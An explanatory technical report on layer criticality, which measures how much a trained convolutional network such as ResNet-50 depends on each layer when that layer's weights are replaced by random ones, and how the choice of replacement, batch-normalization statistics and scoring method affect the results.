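# Layer criticality: measuring which layers a convolutional network relies on

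## The question, and the parts of a convolutional network

Layer criticality measures how much a trained neural network's output changes when a researcher replaces the learned weights of one layer, usually with random numbers, and leaves the other layers unchanged. The researcher does not retrain the network afterwards. If random weights barely change the output, they work about as well in that layer as the learned weights.

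The measure comes from experiments on image classifiers, programs that take a picture and return a label such as "goldfish" or "fire engine". In *Are All Layers Created Equal?*, Zhang, Bengio and Singer (2019) found that resetting one layer to its random starting values often did no harm, even though training adjusts the weights in every layer. Resetting certain other layers raised the error to roughly the level of random guessing, according to the journal version of the paper (Zhang, Bengio and Singer, 2022). On ImageNet, a standard collection of photographs in 1,000 categories, a random guess is right about once in a thousand tries. A layer is called critical if replacing it changes the output strongly, and non-critical if the change is small.

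Gavrikov, Agnihotri and colleagues (2024), in *How Do Training Methods Influence the Utilization of Vision Models?*, expect that engineers could prune non-critical layers without much loss. Zhang and colleagues had a more theoretical interest in why very large networks do well on pictures they weren't trained on. Some explanations rely on the number of weights in a network or their overall size. If layers differ as much as the resets suggest, those measures are too coarse. Judging either claim requires some knowledge of what the layers are and how they connect.

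### From pixels to probabilities

A colour image enters the network as three grids of numbers, one each for red, green and blue. Each grid is a channel. A convolution turns one stack of channels into another. Its weights form small grids called kernels, often three pixels by three. The network lays a kernel over a patch of the image, multiplies each weight by the number under it, adds up the products and writes the sum into the output grid; then it moves the kernel along and repeats. For output channel *k* at position (*i*, *j*), leaving out any constant offset,

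$$y_k(i,j)=\sum_{c}\sum_{u,v} W_{k,c}(u,v)\,x_c(i+u,\,j+v)$$

where *c* runs over the input channels and *u*, *v* over the cells of the kernel. Since the same kernel passes over the whole picture, it responds to its pattern wherever the pattern sits. *Exposing Computer Generated Images by Using Deep Convolutional Neural Networks* (2017) gives the example of a kernel specialized in circles, which picks out circles anywhere in the image. A convolution with kernels of *q* by *q* cells has *q*² × (input channels) × (output channels) weights. A three-by-three convolution from 64 channels to 64 therefore has 36,864.

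A layer is one such operation with its own weights. In a fully connected layer, the other common kind, every output is a weighted sum of all the inputs. Chatterji, Neyshabur and Sedghi (2019), in *The intriguing role of module criticality in the generalization of deep networks*, use the stricter term "module" for a single linear operation, which avoids ambiguity about whether a group of convolutions counts as one layer. A module does not include the non-linear step that usually follows it. In most of the networks discussed here, that step is a ReLU, which turns negative numbers into zero. Without non-linear steps, a chain of convolutions would amount to a single linear operation.

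Before training, a network's weights are random. In *Data-Free Metrics Don't Work*, Mason-Williams, Mason-Williams and Dahlqvist (2026) used a common method for a small classifier of handwritten digits. They drew each weight uniformly between −1/√*n* and 1/√*n*, where *n* is the number of inputs to the layer. The first layer receives the 784 pixels of a digit image, so its weights start between −1/28 and 1/28. The distribution from which a layer's starting weights are drawn is called its initialization distribution. A researcher who later wants "random weights" for a trained layer can either restore the exact numbers it started from or draw new ones from the same distribution.

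At each training step, the computer runs a batch of labelled images through the network, calculates how wrong the outputs are, and shifts every weight slightly in the direction that reduces the error. He, Zhang and colleagues (2015), in *Deep Residual Learning for Image Recognition*, trained their networks on 1.28 million ImageNet images in batches of 256 for up to 600,000 steps, or about 120 passes through the whole collection.

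The last layer gives one number per category. A softmax converts these numbers, *z*₁ to *z*₁₀₀₀ on ImageNet, into positive values that add up to one:

$$p_k=\frac{e^{z_k}}{\sum_{j}e^{z_j}}$$

The category with the largest *p* is the network's answer, but the other 999 values also carry information. Replacing a layer can change those values a lot without changing the answer, and whether a measurement detects this depends on how it scores the change.

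One more operation sits between the layers of most modern classifiers. Sergey Ioffe and Christian Szegedy introduced it in *Batch Normalization* (2015), to counter a nuisance of training: as the weights of early layers change, the numbers arriving at later layers drift. Batch normalization rescales each channel,

$$\hat{x}=\gamma\,\frac{x-\mu}{\sqrt{\sigma^2+\epsilon}}+\beta$$

where *μ* and *σ*² are the channel's mean and variance, *γ* and *β* are learned, and *ε* is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. With it, Ioffe and Szegedy matched the performance of the best ImageNet classifier they tried in 7% of the training steps. During training the mean and variance come from the current batch. At test time the network reuses stored values, so the operation shrinks to multiplying by one constant and adding another. Anyone who overwrites a convolution should keep this in mind, since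 the stored mean and variance describe the outputs of the learned weights and may fit the outputs of random ones badly.

### ResNet-50 as the running example

Kaiming He and colleagues designed the ResNet family because adding layers to a plain network, in which each layer feeds only the next, eventually made it worse, even on its training images. Their plain 34-layer network had a validation error of 28.54% on ImageNet, against 27.94% with 18 layers. They argued that the deeper network should do no worse, because it could in principle copy the shallower one and let its extra layers pass their input through unchanged, but training evidently had trouble finding that solution.

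Their remedy was the skip connection. A group of layers computes some function *F* of its input *x*, and the network adds the input back on at the end:

$$y=F(x)+x$$

The group and its skip connection form a residual block. If a block works best by passing its input through unchanged, training only has to push *F* towards zero, which is easier than making convolutions and ReLUs copy the input exactly. With skip connections, the 34-layer network had an error of 25.03%, lower than the 18-layer network's 27.88%.

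Skip connections also help explain the effects of resetting layers. When someone fills the layers inside a block with random numbers, the skip connection still carries the block's input unchanged to the addition. He and colleagues measured how strongly layers respond in networks trained on CIFAR-10, a set of small pictures in ten classes. Responses were generally smaller in ResNets than in plain networks, and smaller in a 110-layer ResNet than in a 20-layer one, so a single layer in a deep ResNet tends to change the signal only a little. This is a reason to expect many layers to be non-critical, but it doesn't guarantee it, because random weights can also produce an output much larger than the block's input.

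Of this family, Gavrikov and colleagues studied ResNet-50. Its first layer, the stem, is a seven-by-seven convolution that takes an image of 224 by 224 pixels and produces 64 channels. The stem moves its kernels two pixels at a time (a stride of two), which halves the height and width of the grid. A pooling step, which keeps only the largest value in each small neighbourhood and has no weights, halves them again. Four stages of residual blocks follow. The grid shrinks and the number of channels grows from stage to stage.

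ResNet-50 uses bottleneck blocks with three convolutions each. The first is a one-by-one convolution, which mixes channels without combining neighbouring pixels, and it reduces the number of channels. A three-by-three convolution then processes the remaining channels, and another one-by-one convolution restores the original number. This saves computation because the three-by-three convolution processes fewer channels.

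In the first block of each stage, the output has a different shape from the input, so the network cannot simply add the two. He and colleagues put a one-by-one convolution on the skip connection to match the shapes. Gavrikov and colleagues label this convolution "downsample", which fits stages 2 to 4, where it halves the grid's height and width. In stage 1, the grid stays at 56 by 56 and the convolution only increases the number of channels from 64 to 256. Only these four skip connections in ResNet-50 have a convolution.

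| Part | Output grid | Blocks | Channels after the 1×1, 3×3 and 1×1 convolutions | Convolutions in blocks | Convolutions on skip connections |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stem | 112×112 | none | 64, from a single 7×7 convolution | 1 (no block) | 0 |
| Stage 1 | 56×56 | 3 | 64, 64, 256 | 9 | 1 |
| Stage 2 | 28×28 | 4 | 128, 128, 512 | 12 | 1 |
| Stage 3 | 14×14 | 6 | 256, 256, 1024 | 18 | 1 |
| Stage 4 | 7×7 | 3 | 512, 512, 2048 | 9 | 1 |

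After stage 4, the network averages each of the 2,048 channels over its grid and passes the averages to the classifier, a fully connected layer with 1,000 outputs. It then applies a softmax to those outputs.

The table adds up to 53 convolutions: one in the stem, 48 in the sixteen blocks and four on skip connections. Including the classifier, there are 54 layers with weights that could be replaced. The "50" in the name leaves out the four skip-connection convolutions.

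Gavrikov and colleagues label each layer by stage, block (counted from zero) and convolution, so "3.5 conv2" is the three-by-three convolution in the last of the six blocks of stage 3. It has 589,824 weights, about sixty times the stem's 9,408, but evidently matters less to the output. Across fifty ResNet-50 models, they found the stem critical every time, while 3.5 conv2 averaged only 36% on a scale where values near 100% mark a critical layer.

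### Ablation, and what a replacement can show

Replacing a layer's weights is similar to ablation, which means removing or disabling part of a system to find out what it contributes. Meyes, Lu and colleagues (2019), in *Ablation Studies in Artificial Neural Networks*, took the idea from neuroscience, where researchers damage a small area of an animal's brain and observe which abilities suffer. They tried it on a digit classifier with 20 units in its first hidden layer, where a unit is a single number that the network computes on the way to its answer. Disabling one of these units lowered accuracy by 44.5 percentage points, while disabling another lowered it by 1.4.

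Machine-learning papers also use "ablation study" for a different exercise, in which the designers leave out a component, train the network again and compare results. The two kinds of study can give different results. Hütten, Hölken and colleagues (2025), in *Detection Transformers Under the Knife*, compared them for DETR, a network that finds objects in pictures with an encoder followed by a decoder. DETR's designers had reported a loss of 3.9 points from removing the whole encoder before training, and a larger loss, 8.2 points, from taking predictions after the first decoder block instead of the last. Hütten and colleagues instead zeroed weights in the finished network and found that the encoder's attention layers were the most sensitive part. Zeroing half of those layers' input weights took 39 points off a measure of how well the predicted boxes fit the objects. The scales differ, so the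 sizes of the losses can't be compared, but the order of importance was reversed. A network trained without a component can find another way to do the job, but a finished network can't adapt to the loss. Layer criticality is also measured on finished networks.

Researchers who remove part of a network must choose what to put in its place. *Unboxing the Black Box* (2025), a survey of methods for working out how networks compute, lists zeros and average values as the usual options, and warns that zeros can cause disruptions that never occur in the network's normal operation. Random weights might cause similar disruptions.

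The inference that the experiment supports is narrow, and it helps to write it down. Let *θᵢ* be the learned weights of layer *i*, *θ*₋ᵢ all the other weights, and *r* the replacement. The experiment compares

$$f(x;\,\theta_i,\theta_{-i})\quad\text{with}\quad f(x;\,r,\theta_{-i})$$

for many images *x*. If the outputs differ, the output depended on layer *i* having its learned weights and not *r*, given all the other weights as they were. The last condition is easy to forget. Suppose two layers do the same job and either is enough. Replacing one of them changes nothing, and so does replacing the other, but replacing both at once may wreck the network. Meyes and colleagues saw an effect of this sort among the units of their digit classifier, where disabling two units together did more damage than the two separate losses added up. A low score for one layer is therefore compatible with that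 layer doing real work for which the rest of the network has a spare. A high score leaves open what the layer computes, and even whether the trouble came from losing its weights or from feeding noise to the layers after it.

### Where the measure comes from, and its names

Zhang and colleagues presented the phenomenon at a workshop in 2019. In their ResNets they reset whole residual blocks at a time. In a 2020 conference paper, Chatterji and colleagues reset single modules and defined a score based on how far a module's weights can be moved back towards their starting values before the network's training error rises past a limit. In 2024, Gavrikov and colleagues returned to plain random replacement, layer by layer, and tested how the training method affects the result when the architecture and training images stay the same. In 2026, Mason-Williams and colleagues called the phenomenon well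 established and used it to test other claims about trained networks. All of them use "critical" for layers that the network cannot spare, but they use three different terms for what this report calls "non-critical" layers: "robust" in the 2019 workshop paper and the 2022 journal abstract, "ambient" in the body of one version of the same work, and "auxiliary" in Gavrikov and colleagues. "Criticality" also has an unrelated meaning in the physics of phase transitions, which Vock and Meisel (2025), in *Critical dynamics governs deep learning*, apply to networks poised between active and inactive dynamics.

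## Replacing one layer's weights

Papers on layer criticality differ in what replaces a layer's learned weights, and a layer can be critical under one replacement but not under another.

Suppose a network has *D* layers with weights and trains for *T* epochs, an epoch being one pass through the training images. Let $\theta_d^t$ be the weights of layer *d* after epoch *t*. The layer starts at $\theta_d^0$, a random draw from its initialization distribution $\mathcal{P}_d$, and ends at $\theta_d^T$. Zhang and colleagues saved a copy of all the weights (a checkpoint) at every epoch. To test layer *d*, they ran the network with the weights

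$$(\theta_1^T,\dots,\theta_{d-1}^T,\;r,\;\theta_{d+1}^T,\dots,\theta_D^T)$$

where *r* is the replacement. The table lists the common choices.

| Intervention | What changes | What the researcher needs |
|---|---|---|
| Re-initialization | $r=\theta_d^0$ | The exact starting weights |
| Rewinding | $r=\theta_d^t$ for some earlier epoch *t* | A checkpoint from that epoch |
| Re-randomization | *r* is a new draw from $\mathcal{P}_d$ | The initialization distribution |
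| Zeroing | $r=0$ | Only the trained network |
| Block deletion | A residual block returns *x* instead of *F*(*x*) + *x* | A skip connection without weights |

Re-initialization is rewinding to epoch 0. Zhang and colleagues use "re-initialization" for every checkpoint, while Chatterji and colleagues speak of rewinding throughout.

### What each replacement tests

Re-initialization tests whether training a layer mattered to the finished network. It returns one layer to its starting weights, which in Zhang and colleagues' experiments discards that layer's 100 epochs of training. If accuracy holds up, the layer's final weights were hardly better than the random ones it started with. *Analysing Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents Trained with Domain Randomisation* (2019) applies the same reset to networks that learn by trial and reward. It points out that if some layers can be reset with little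 effect on performance, the network has fewer effective parameters than its total count, since the starting weights don't depend on the training data.

Rewinding a layer to later checkpoints also shows when training made the changes that the final network relies on. If the layer fails with its weights from epoch 0 but works with those from epoch 10, those changes happened in the first ten epochs.

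Both tests require weights saved during training. Public model collections usually contain only the final weights, and the starting weights can't be recovered from those. Re-randomization avoids this problem because drawing new weights requires only the distribution. Gavrikov and colleagues could therefore use it on all fifty public ResNet-50 models they studied, matching the distribution to the one each training method had used. The result also depends on the particular draw. They drew new weights three times per layer and reported the mean, but the standard error reached 45% for a few layers in some models.

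In a plain network, setting a layer's weights to zero is almost useless for measuring criticality, though it looks simpler than using random weights. If every weight in a layer is zero, the image no longer affects anything after that layer, so the network gives the same answer for every image and all layers look critical. Random weights still pass on some information about the image.

In a residual block without batch normalization or constant offsets, zeroing the last convolution makes *F*(*x*) zero, which amounts to deleting the block. With batch normalization after that convolution, each channel of *F*(*x*) instead becomes the constant

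$$\beta-\frac{\gamma\mu}{\sqrt{\sigma^2+\epsilon}}$$

and the block adds this constant to its input at every position. A constant isn't necessarily harmless. For a related test, which freezes a network's memory to see whether the network uses it, *Analysing Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents Trained with Domain Randomisation* recommends the memory's average value over zero, because the network may have come to depend on a fixed offset.

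Deleting a residual block requires no replacement weights, because the block's input passes directly to the next layer. Veit, Wilber and Belongie deleted residual blocks in 2016 with little loss of accuracy. In ResNet-50, twelve of the sixteen blocks can be deleted entirely, but the other four still need the convolution on their skip connection.

### Random weights in one convolution

ResNet-50's three-by-three convolution 3.5 conv2 makes a convenient example. It has 256 input and 256 output channels. Each output number is a weighted sum of 3 × 3 × 256 = 2,304 inputs, and this count is the layer's fan-in. He initialization, the standard method that Chatterji and colleagues used, draws each weight from a distribution with mean zero and standard deviation

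$$\sqrt{\frac{2}{\text{fan-in}}}=\sqrt{\frac{2}{2304}}\approx 0.03$$

The 2 compensates for the ReLU. Suppose the numbers that enter a ReLU are spread evenly around zero and have a mean square of *v*. The ReLU turns the negative half into zeros, which leaves a mean square of *v*/2. The convolution then adds up *n* products, with independent weights of variance 2/*n*. Averaged over many draws, its output has a mean square of

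$$n\times\frac{2}{n}\times\frac{v}{2}=v$$

So the signal comes out as large as it was before the ReLU. *Fixup Initialization* (2019) describes the general aim of standard initialization methods as keeping a network's internal signals from vanishing or exploding.

In a plain network, the next layer now receives values of a reasonable size, but they no longer represent the patterns the replaced layer had learned. Output channel 17, for example, used to respond to one of those patterns. With random weights, it is an arbitrary mixture of all 256 input channels, and the next layer multiplies it by weights that were trained for the old channel. Much of the information about the image is probably still there, spread across 256 such mixtures, and later layers might learn to use it with further training. But the network isn't trained further, and it has no path around the replaced layer.

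In a residual block, how much the intact copy of *x* on the skip connection helps depends on the size of *F*(*x*). Take a block that applies a ReLU and a convolution, then another ReLU and another convolution, with no batch normalization. If both convolutions have fresh He weights, *F*(*x*) has about the same mean square as *x* and, on average, no correlation with it. The sum has a mean square of 2*v*, of which half comes from the input and half is noise. (*Fixup Initialization* shows that this growth, repeated over many blocks, makes the variance of an untrained ResNet increase exponentially with depth if nothing normalizes it.)

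The result is different if the new weights come from the uniform distribution between −1/√*n* and 1/√*n*, which Mason-Williams and colleagues used for their digit classifier. Its variance is 1/(3*n*), a sixth of the He value. Each convolution then reduces the mean square to a sixth, so the two together reduce it to a thirty-sixth, and noise makes up less than 3% of the sum. People use both distributions to start training, and the same block could look critical with one and non-critical with the other. This is a good reason to match the distribution to the model, as Gavrikov and colleagues did.

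Zhang and colleagues found that residual blocks which survived re-initialization also survived re-randomization, but the final classifier, which has no skip connection, survived only re-initialization. They suggest that the skip connection may dominate the rest of the block. By the arithmetic above, that explanation works only if the random weights make *F*(*x*) small compared with *x*. It also works less well for the first block of a stage, where the skip connection can have its own convolution. If the reset includes that convolution, no untouched copy of the input reaches the addition.

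### When the two random resets disagree

The results of re-initialization and re-randomization differ most clearly in a small network without skip connections that Zhang and colleagues trained on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits. The network has three fully connected layers with 256 outputs each, followed by a classifier with ten outputs, so it has four sets of weights to replace.

Re-randomizing any one of the four layers reduced accuracy to the level of random guessing. Returning one layer at a time to its starting weights (re-initializing it) showed that only the first was critical. The network still worked with any one of the other three re-initialized.

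The second layer's starting weights and its new random weights come from the same distribution, and neither set contains anything learned from digits. The network works with the starting weights, so its failure after re-randomization can't show that it needs what the second layer learned. The two sets differ only in that the other layers trained alongside the starting weights. At the beginning of training, the third layer received the particular mixtures that the second layer's starting weights produced, and its own weights changed to make use of them. New random weights produce different mixtures. Shuffling the second layer's 256 outputs would cause similar trouble, because the layer would still compute the same features but the third layer would apply its weights to the wrong ones.

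This explains why a new draw does more harm than the old one, but not why the first layer fails even with its own starting weights. Zhang and colleagues found no clear link between how far training moved a layer's weights and whether the layer survived replacement, whether they measured the root-mean-square change per weight or the largest change in any single weight. They also saw a sharp break after the first layer, rather than the gradual change from layer to layer they would have expected if training updates grew as they moved back from the output to the first layer.

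For the MNIST network, re-randomizing a layer is a harsher test than resetting it to its starting weights. Re-randomization removes both the layer's training and its fit with neighbouring layers, so a layer may fail the test only because it lost that fit. Gavrikov and colleagues' scores all come from re-randomization, so some of the layers they call critical might work well with their original starting weights, which were not kept.

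### Single convolutions or whole blocks

Researchers also have to decide how much to replace at once. Zhang et al. reset whole residual blocks, while Chatterji et al. and Gavrikov et al. reset single layers, including the convolutions on skip connections. For ResNet-50, resetting by block gives 18 measurements (sixteen blocks, the stem and the classifier), while resetting by layer gives 54. Resetting the last block of stage 3 replaces 1,114,112 convolution weights, just over half of which are in one layer, 3.5 conv2.

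Resetting one module at a time can show which part of a block is critical. In a ResNet-18, Chatterji and colleagues found that the second convolution in the first block of stage 2 was critical, while most other modules were not. Resetting the whole block would not have shown which of its convolutions was critical.

A block's score is not the sum or average of its convolutions' scores. A block may survive the loss of any one convolution but fail when all of them are replaced, for the same reason that a network with a spare copy of a layer can lose either copy but not both. Replacing one convolution can also do more damage than replacing all of them. In a block without batch normalization or constant offsets, multiplying the first convolution's weights by 10 and dividing the last one's by 10 leaves the block's output unchanged, because scaling a ReLU's input by a positive factor scales its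 output by the same factor. If only the last convolution then receives random weights of standard size, its inputs are still ten times larger than before the rescaling, so its output is ten times larger than it would otherwise be and may swamp the skip connection. If all the block's convolutions receive random weights, the rescaling has no effect because it is replaced along with the old weights.

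A single convolution's score can therefore depend on how training divided the scale between the convolutions of a block, even though this division doesn't change the block's function. Whole-block resets don't have this problem, but they give less detail.

Replacing still larger parts serves other purposes. *Playing the Network Backward* (2026), for instance, re-initializes layers cumulatively from the output back to the input. This procedure, called cascading randomization, tests whether methods for explaining a network's answers depend on its learned weights at all. Because the damage accumulates, the test doesn't isolate any one layer's contribution.

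### Old batch-normalization statistics, new weights

In ResNet-50, batch normalization follows every convolution. When Gavrikov and colleagues replaced a convolution's weights, they left the batch normalization unchanged to avoid problems with signal propagation. But its stored means and variances were computed with the learned weights, so keeping them with the replacement weights causes another propagation problem.

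*Input-Layer Starvation* (2026), a study of pruned networks that detect attacks on connected devices, sets out how the stored values arise. After each training batch, the computer updates the running mean by

$$\mu\leftarrow(1-m)\,\mu+m\,\mu_B$$

where $\mu_B$ is the mean of the current batch and *m* is 0.1 by default. It updates the variance in the same way. A value from 50 batches ago has a weight of only 0.9⁵⁰, or about half a percent, so the stored statistics describe the network as it was at the very end of training.

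Now suppose that one channel of the learned convolution has outputs with mean 0 and variance 0.25. A random replacement also gives mean 0, but variance 4. Take *γ* = 1 and *β* = 0, and ignore *ε*. Batch normalization divides by the stored standard deviation, √0.25 = 0.5. The learned outputs, which have a standard deviation of 0.5, come out at 1 as intended. The random outputs have a standard deviation of 2 and come out at 4, four times too large. In general, the error is a factor of

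$$\sqrt{\frac{\sigma^2_{\text{new}}}{\sigma^2_{\text{stored}}}}$$

If the two variances were swapped, the activations would be four times too small. The stored mean can be wrong too. If it were 1 while the random outputs still averaged 0, every output would also shift by −1/0.5 = −2.

Later batch normalization layers don't correct the scale error at test time, because they also use stored statistics. The fluctuations in *F*(*x*) are four times larger at the addition than they would be with correct statistics, so the intact input from the skip connection makes up a smaller share of the sum. In training mode, the network would use the current batch's variance, which would remove the factor of four.

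Mismatches of this size occurred in *Evaluation Resolution Confounds Learning-Rule Comparisons in Model-Brain RSA of Early Visual Cortex* (2026), which compares networks' responses with recordings from the brain. Its untrained network had stored means of 0 and variances of 1, because no data had passed through it in training mode. The stored variance was wrong by a factor of 7 at the first block, 37 at the second and 202 at the third, so the scale was wrong by factors of about 2.6, 6 and 14. Since the whole network was untrained, these figures don't apply to a trained network with one random layer. The uncorrected version matched the brain data best, so a large mismatch doesn't lower the score on every measure.

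After a layer's weights are replaced, the network's stored normalization means and variances may no longer match its activations, which can hurt classification badly. *Adaptive Signal Resuscitation* (2026) recalibrated networks after pruning had removed a large share of their weights. Recalibration runs images through the network in training mode to collect new means and variances, without changing any weights. On CIFAR-10, 20 steps of this raised median accuracy from 15.20% to 82.86%. In *DeepWeightFlow* (2026), where another model generated all the weights of a set of ResNet-18s, accuracy was 10% before recalibration and averaged about 93% after it. Neither experiment replaced a single layer, but in both, mismatched statistics alone made accuracy very low even though the weights were good. *Switchable Activation Networks* (2026) adds that recalibration is especially important in networks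 with skip connections, and less so in plain ones such as VGG.

A researcher could re-estimate the batch normalization statistics after each replacement. *Layer-wise Input Recoverability in Deep Neural Networks* (2026) does something similar when it compares trained layers with random ones, re-estimating the random layer's statistics on pieces of training images. Resetting the stored mean to 0 and variance to 1 is a poorer fix. In the toy case, the random outputs would keep their standard deviation of 2 and still be twice as large as they should be.

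However, recalibration changes more than the one layer. If it covers the whole network, every later mean and variance adapts to the random weights, and the experiment no longer holds everything else fixed. Updating only the statistics directly after the replaced convolution would be a narrower correction. Timing can also matter. *Network of Theseus (like the ship)* (2025), which gradually swaps the parts of a trained network for different ones, found that recalibrating while the new parts were learning to imitate the old ones made the final network worse. It instead froze batch normalization during the swap and recalibrated afterwards. For layer criticality, leaving the statistics alone is defensible if they count as part of the trained network, but a high score may then partly reflect the wrong scale.

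Zhang and colleagues mostly avoided the issue by training without batch normalization. They also left out weight decay, a penalty that keeps weights small. Without either, their ResNet-50 had an ImageNet error of 34.8%, compared with 25.0% with both. When they did test ResNet-50s with batch normalization, they found that for many layers, rewinding to epoch 1 did more damage than rewinding to the starting weights. They suspected that large early changes in "the parameters or statistics" were the cause. On CIFAR-10, with weight decay as well, the weights were further from their starting values after epoch 1 than at the end of training, but on ImageNet the pattern was unclear. In the 2019 paper, they don't specify whether a reset also restored the old means and variances, so a mismatch in scale could account for some of the damage.

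## Scoring the change in the output

After changing a layer's weights, the researcher compares the outputs of the trained and altered networks on every test image and reduces the differences to a single number. Zhang and colleagues count the additional mistakes, while Gavrikov and colleagues measure how far the output probabilities have moved. Changing a layer's weights can cause almost no additional mistakes and still move the probabilities noticeably.

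### Additional mistakes, or the distance between outputs

Take *N* test images. Let $y_n$ be the correct category of image *n*, $p_n$ the trained network's softmax output for it, and $q_n$ the output after replacing layer *d*. The rise in test error is

$$\Delta_d=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N}\Big(\mathbf{1}[\arg\max q_n\neq y_n]-\mathbf{1}[\arg\max p_n\neq y_n]\Big)$$

where arg max picks the category with the largest probability, and **1**[…] is 1 if the condition in brackets holds and 0 if it doesn't. Zhang and colleagues report the altered network's error next to the intact network's, and Δ is the difference between the two.

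Gavrikov and colleagues treat each output as an arrow in a space with 1,000 dimensions, one per ImageNet category, and compare the directions of the two arrows:

$$C_d=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N}\left(1-\frac{p_n\cdot q_n}{\lVert p_n\rVert\,\lVert q_n\rVert}\right)$$

The dot product $p_n\cdot q_n$ multiplies the two probabilities for each category and adds up the products. The length $\lVert p_n\rVert$ is the square root of the sum of the squared probabilities. The fraction is the cosine of the angle between the arrows, and one minus the cosine is the cosine distance.

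Because probabilities are never negative, the cosine and the distance both stay between 0 and 1 here. A distance of 0 means that the outputs are identical. Cosine ignores the length of the arrows, but two sets of probabilities that point in the same direction must be equal, because each set adds up to 1. The distance approaches 1 when the altered network puts almost all its probability on categories to which the original gave almost none.

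The formula for $C_d$ doesn't contain $y_n$, so the score needs no labels. It also detects a change from one wrong answer to another. If the trained network classifies a goldfish as a fire engine and the altered network classifies it as a teapot, the error stays the same but the cosine distance is large. Test error also misses changes that cancel out, such as when a replacement spoils 50 correct answers and fixes 50 wrong ones.

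A hypothetical example with three categories and three images shows how the scores differ. For each image, the trained network outputs (0.7, 0.2, 0.1) and category one is correct.

| Image | Output after replacement | Cosine distance | Answer after replacement |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (0.5, 0.3, 0.2) | 0.051 | Right |
| 2 | (0.3, 0.6, 0.1) | 0.318 | Wrong |
| 3 | (0.1, 0.2, 0.7) | 0.667 | Wrong |
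| Mean | | 0.345 | One of three right |

For the first image, the dot product is 0.35 + 0.06 + 0.02 = 0.43 and the lengths are √0.54 and √0.38, so the cosine is 0.949 and the distance 0.051. Over the three images, the criticality is 0.345, or about 35%. Accuracy falls from 100% to 33%, a drop of 67 percentage points.

The second and third images contribute equally to the accuracy drop, although the third output changed much more. The first image contributes nothing, although its top probability fell from 0.7 to 0.5. If category two had been correct for the third image, the network would have been wrong about that image both before and after the replacement. The accuracy drop would then shrink to 33 points, but the cosine score would still be 0.345.

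The accuracy drop also has a ceiling that varies from model to model. Gavrikov and colleagues' fifty models range in ImageNet accuracy from 54.5% to 80.3%. Reducing the weakest to random guessing lowers its accuracy by about 54 points, while doing the same to the strongest lowers it by about 80. The cosine score isn't capped by a model's original accuracy, which makes it useful for comparing models of unequal accuracy.

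Mason-Williams and colleagues' results show how far the two kinds of score can diverge. They trained 100 copies of a six-layer digit classifier, which averaged 96.8% accuracy, and measured the change in probabilities by the Jensen-Shannon distance, which, like cosine distance, is zero for identical outputs. Returning the third, fourth or fifth layer to its starting weights lowered accuracy by less than 2 points, but the distance was about 0.3. When re-randomizing a layer made accuracy collapse, the distance was about 0.71. The resets that barely lowered accuracy had therefore changed the probabilities substantially, mostly without changing the predicted digit.

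The two measures can also rank layers differently. Resetting the second layer lowered accuracy by 6.3 points and resetting the fifth lowered it by 1.7, yet the distance was smaller for the second layer (0.27) than for the fifth (0.33). Mason-Williams and colleagues still conclude that a replacement that preserves accuracy also approximately preserves the network's predictions. Across both kinds of replacement, they found a rank correlation of −0.87 between the change in accuracy and the distance. Much of that correlation may come from the wide gap between harmless and very damaging replacements, and it is weaker evidence about the order of layers whose replacement does only modest damage.

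In language models, the choice of score can change which regions of the network look critical. *Demystifying the Roles of LLM Layers in Retrieval, Knowledge, and Reasoning* (2025) reports that only the first few layers look critical when the score is the probability the model assigns to given text, but that middle and deeper layers are also indispensable when the model has to generate its own answers. That experiment removed layers instead of randomizing them, but the same problem of choosing a score arises.

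Gavrikov and colleagues use cosine similarity to compare final probabilities. Some work on language models instead uses it to compare a layer's input with its output. In *Rethinking Layer Relevance in Large Language Models Beyond Cosine Similarity*, Hinostroza and colleagues (2026) consider this a poor predictor of how much performance is lost when the layer is removed.

### The procedure, step by step

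With Gavrikov and colleagues' settings, the measurement for one ResNet-50 runs as follows.

1. Load the trained model in test mode, so that batch normalization uses its stored means and variances.
2. Pick 10,000 random images from the ImageNet validation set, run them through the model and save the 10,000 softmax outputs.
3. Choose a layer and keep a copy of its learned weights. Overwrite them with a random draw from the initialization distribution that this model's training method used. Leave every other weight alone, including those of batch normalization.
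4. Run the same 10,000 images again. Calculate the cosine distance between the old and new output for each image, and average the distances.
5. Repeat steps 3 and 4 with two more random draws for the same layer.
6. Record the mean of the three averages as the layer's criticality, along with their spread. Put the learned weights back.
7. Go on to the next layer, until all 54 have a score.

Zhang and colleagues' score is instead the difference between the number of wrong answers in step 2 and the number in step 4. Re-initialization uses the saved starting weights in step 3 and doesn't need step 5, since there is only one set of them.

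The cost is easy to calculate:

$$54\ \text{layers}\times 3\ \text{draws}\times 10{,}000\ \text{images}=1{,}620{,}000\ \text{forward passes}$$

A forward pass is one run of one image through the network. The reference outputs in step 2 add another 10,000 forward passes. The total for one model is about as many images as one and a quarter passes through ImageNet's training set, whereas standard training makes 90 passes and also calculates weight updates. Measuring a model therefore takes much less computation than training it. Fifty models need about 81 million forward passes, and Gavrikov and colleagues say they used only 10,000 images because of the computation required.

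Replacing a layer doesn't affect anything before it, so an implementation could reduce computation by storing the layer's input and starting from there. For the final classifier, this would mean storing just 2,048 numbers per image and skipping all 53 convolutions. For early layers, the stored inputs take up more memory and little computation is skipped.

### How much three random draws can settle

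Ten thousand images are enough to estimate the score precisely for any single draw of the random weights. The distances lie between 0 and 1, so their standard deviation is at most about 0.5, and the standard error of their mean is at most 0.5/√10,000 = 0.005, or half a percentage point. The random weights probably add much more uncertainty, since Gavrikov and colleagues report a standard error of up to 45% for a few layers.

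The 45% figure is too large to be a standard error calculated in the usual way, as the sample standard deviation divided by the square root of the number of measurements. For three scores between 0 and 1, the standard error is at most 33 percentage points, which occurs when two scores are 0 and one is 1, or the reverse. The 45% may instead be a standard deviation or a percentage of the mean. If it is a standard deviation, the standard error is about 26 percentage points, which is still very large.

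Suppose a layer scores 0.05, 0.05 and 1.00 on three draws of random weights. The mean is 0.37 and the standard deviation is about 0.45. The mean isn't close to any of the scores, because two draws barely changed the output and the third changed it completely. A layer that scored 0.37 on every draw would have the same criticality, even though its effect on the output would be moderate whichever weights were drawn.

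Three draws are most informative when all the scores are close to 1, because random weights then evidently tend to do serious damage. Three low scores are weaker evidence that random weights are harmless. If one draw in five wrecks the network, the chance that three draws all turn out harmless is 0.8³, or 51%. With ten draws per layer, as Mason-Williams and colleagues used for their larger models, it is 11%. Three harmless draws in a row are compatible, at the usual 95% level, with as many as 63% of draws doing harm.

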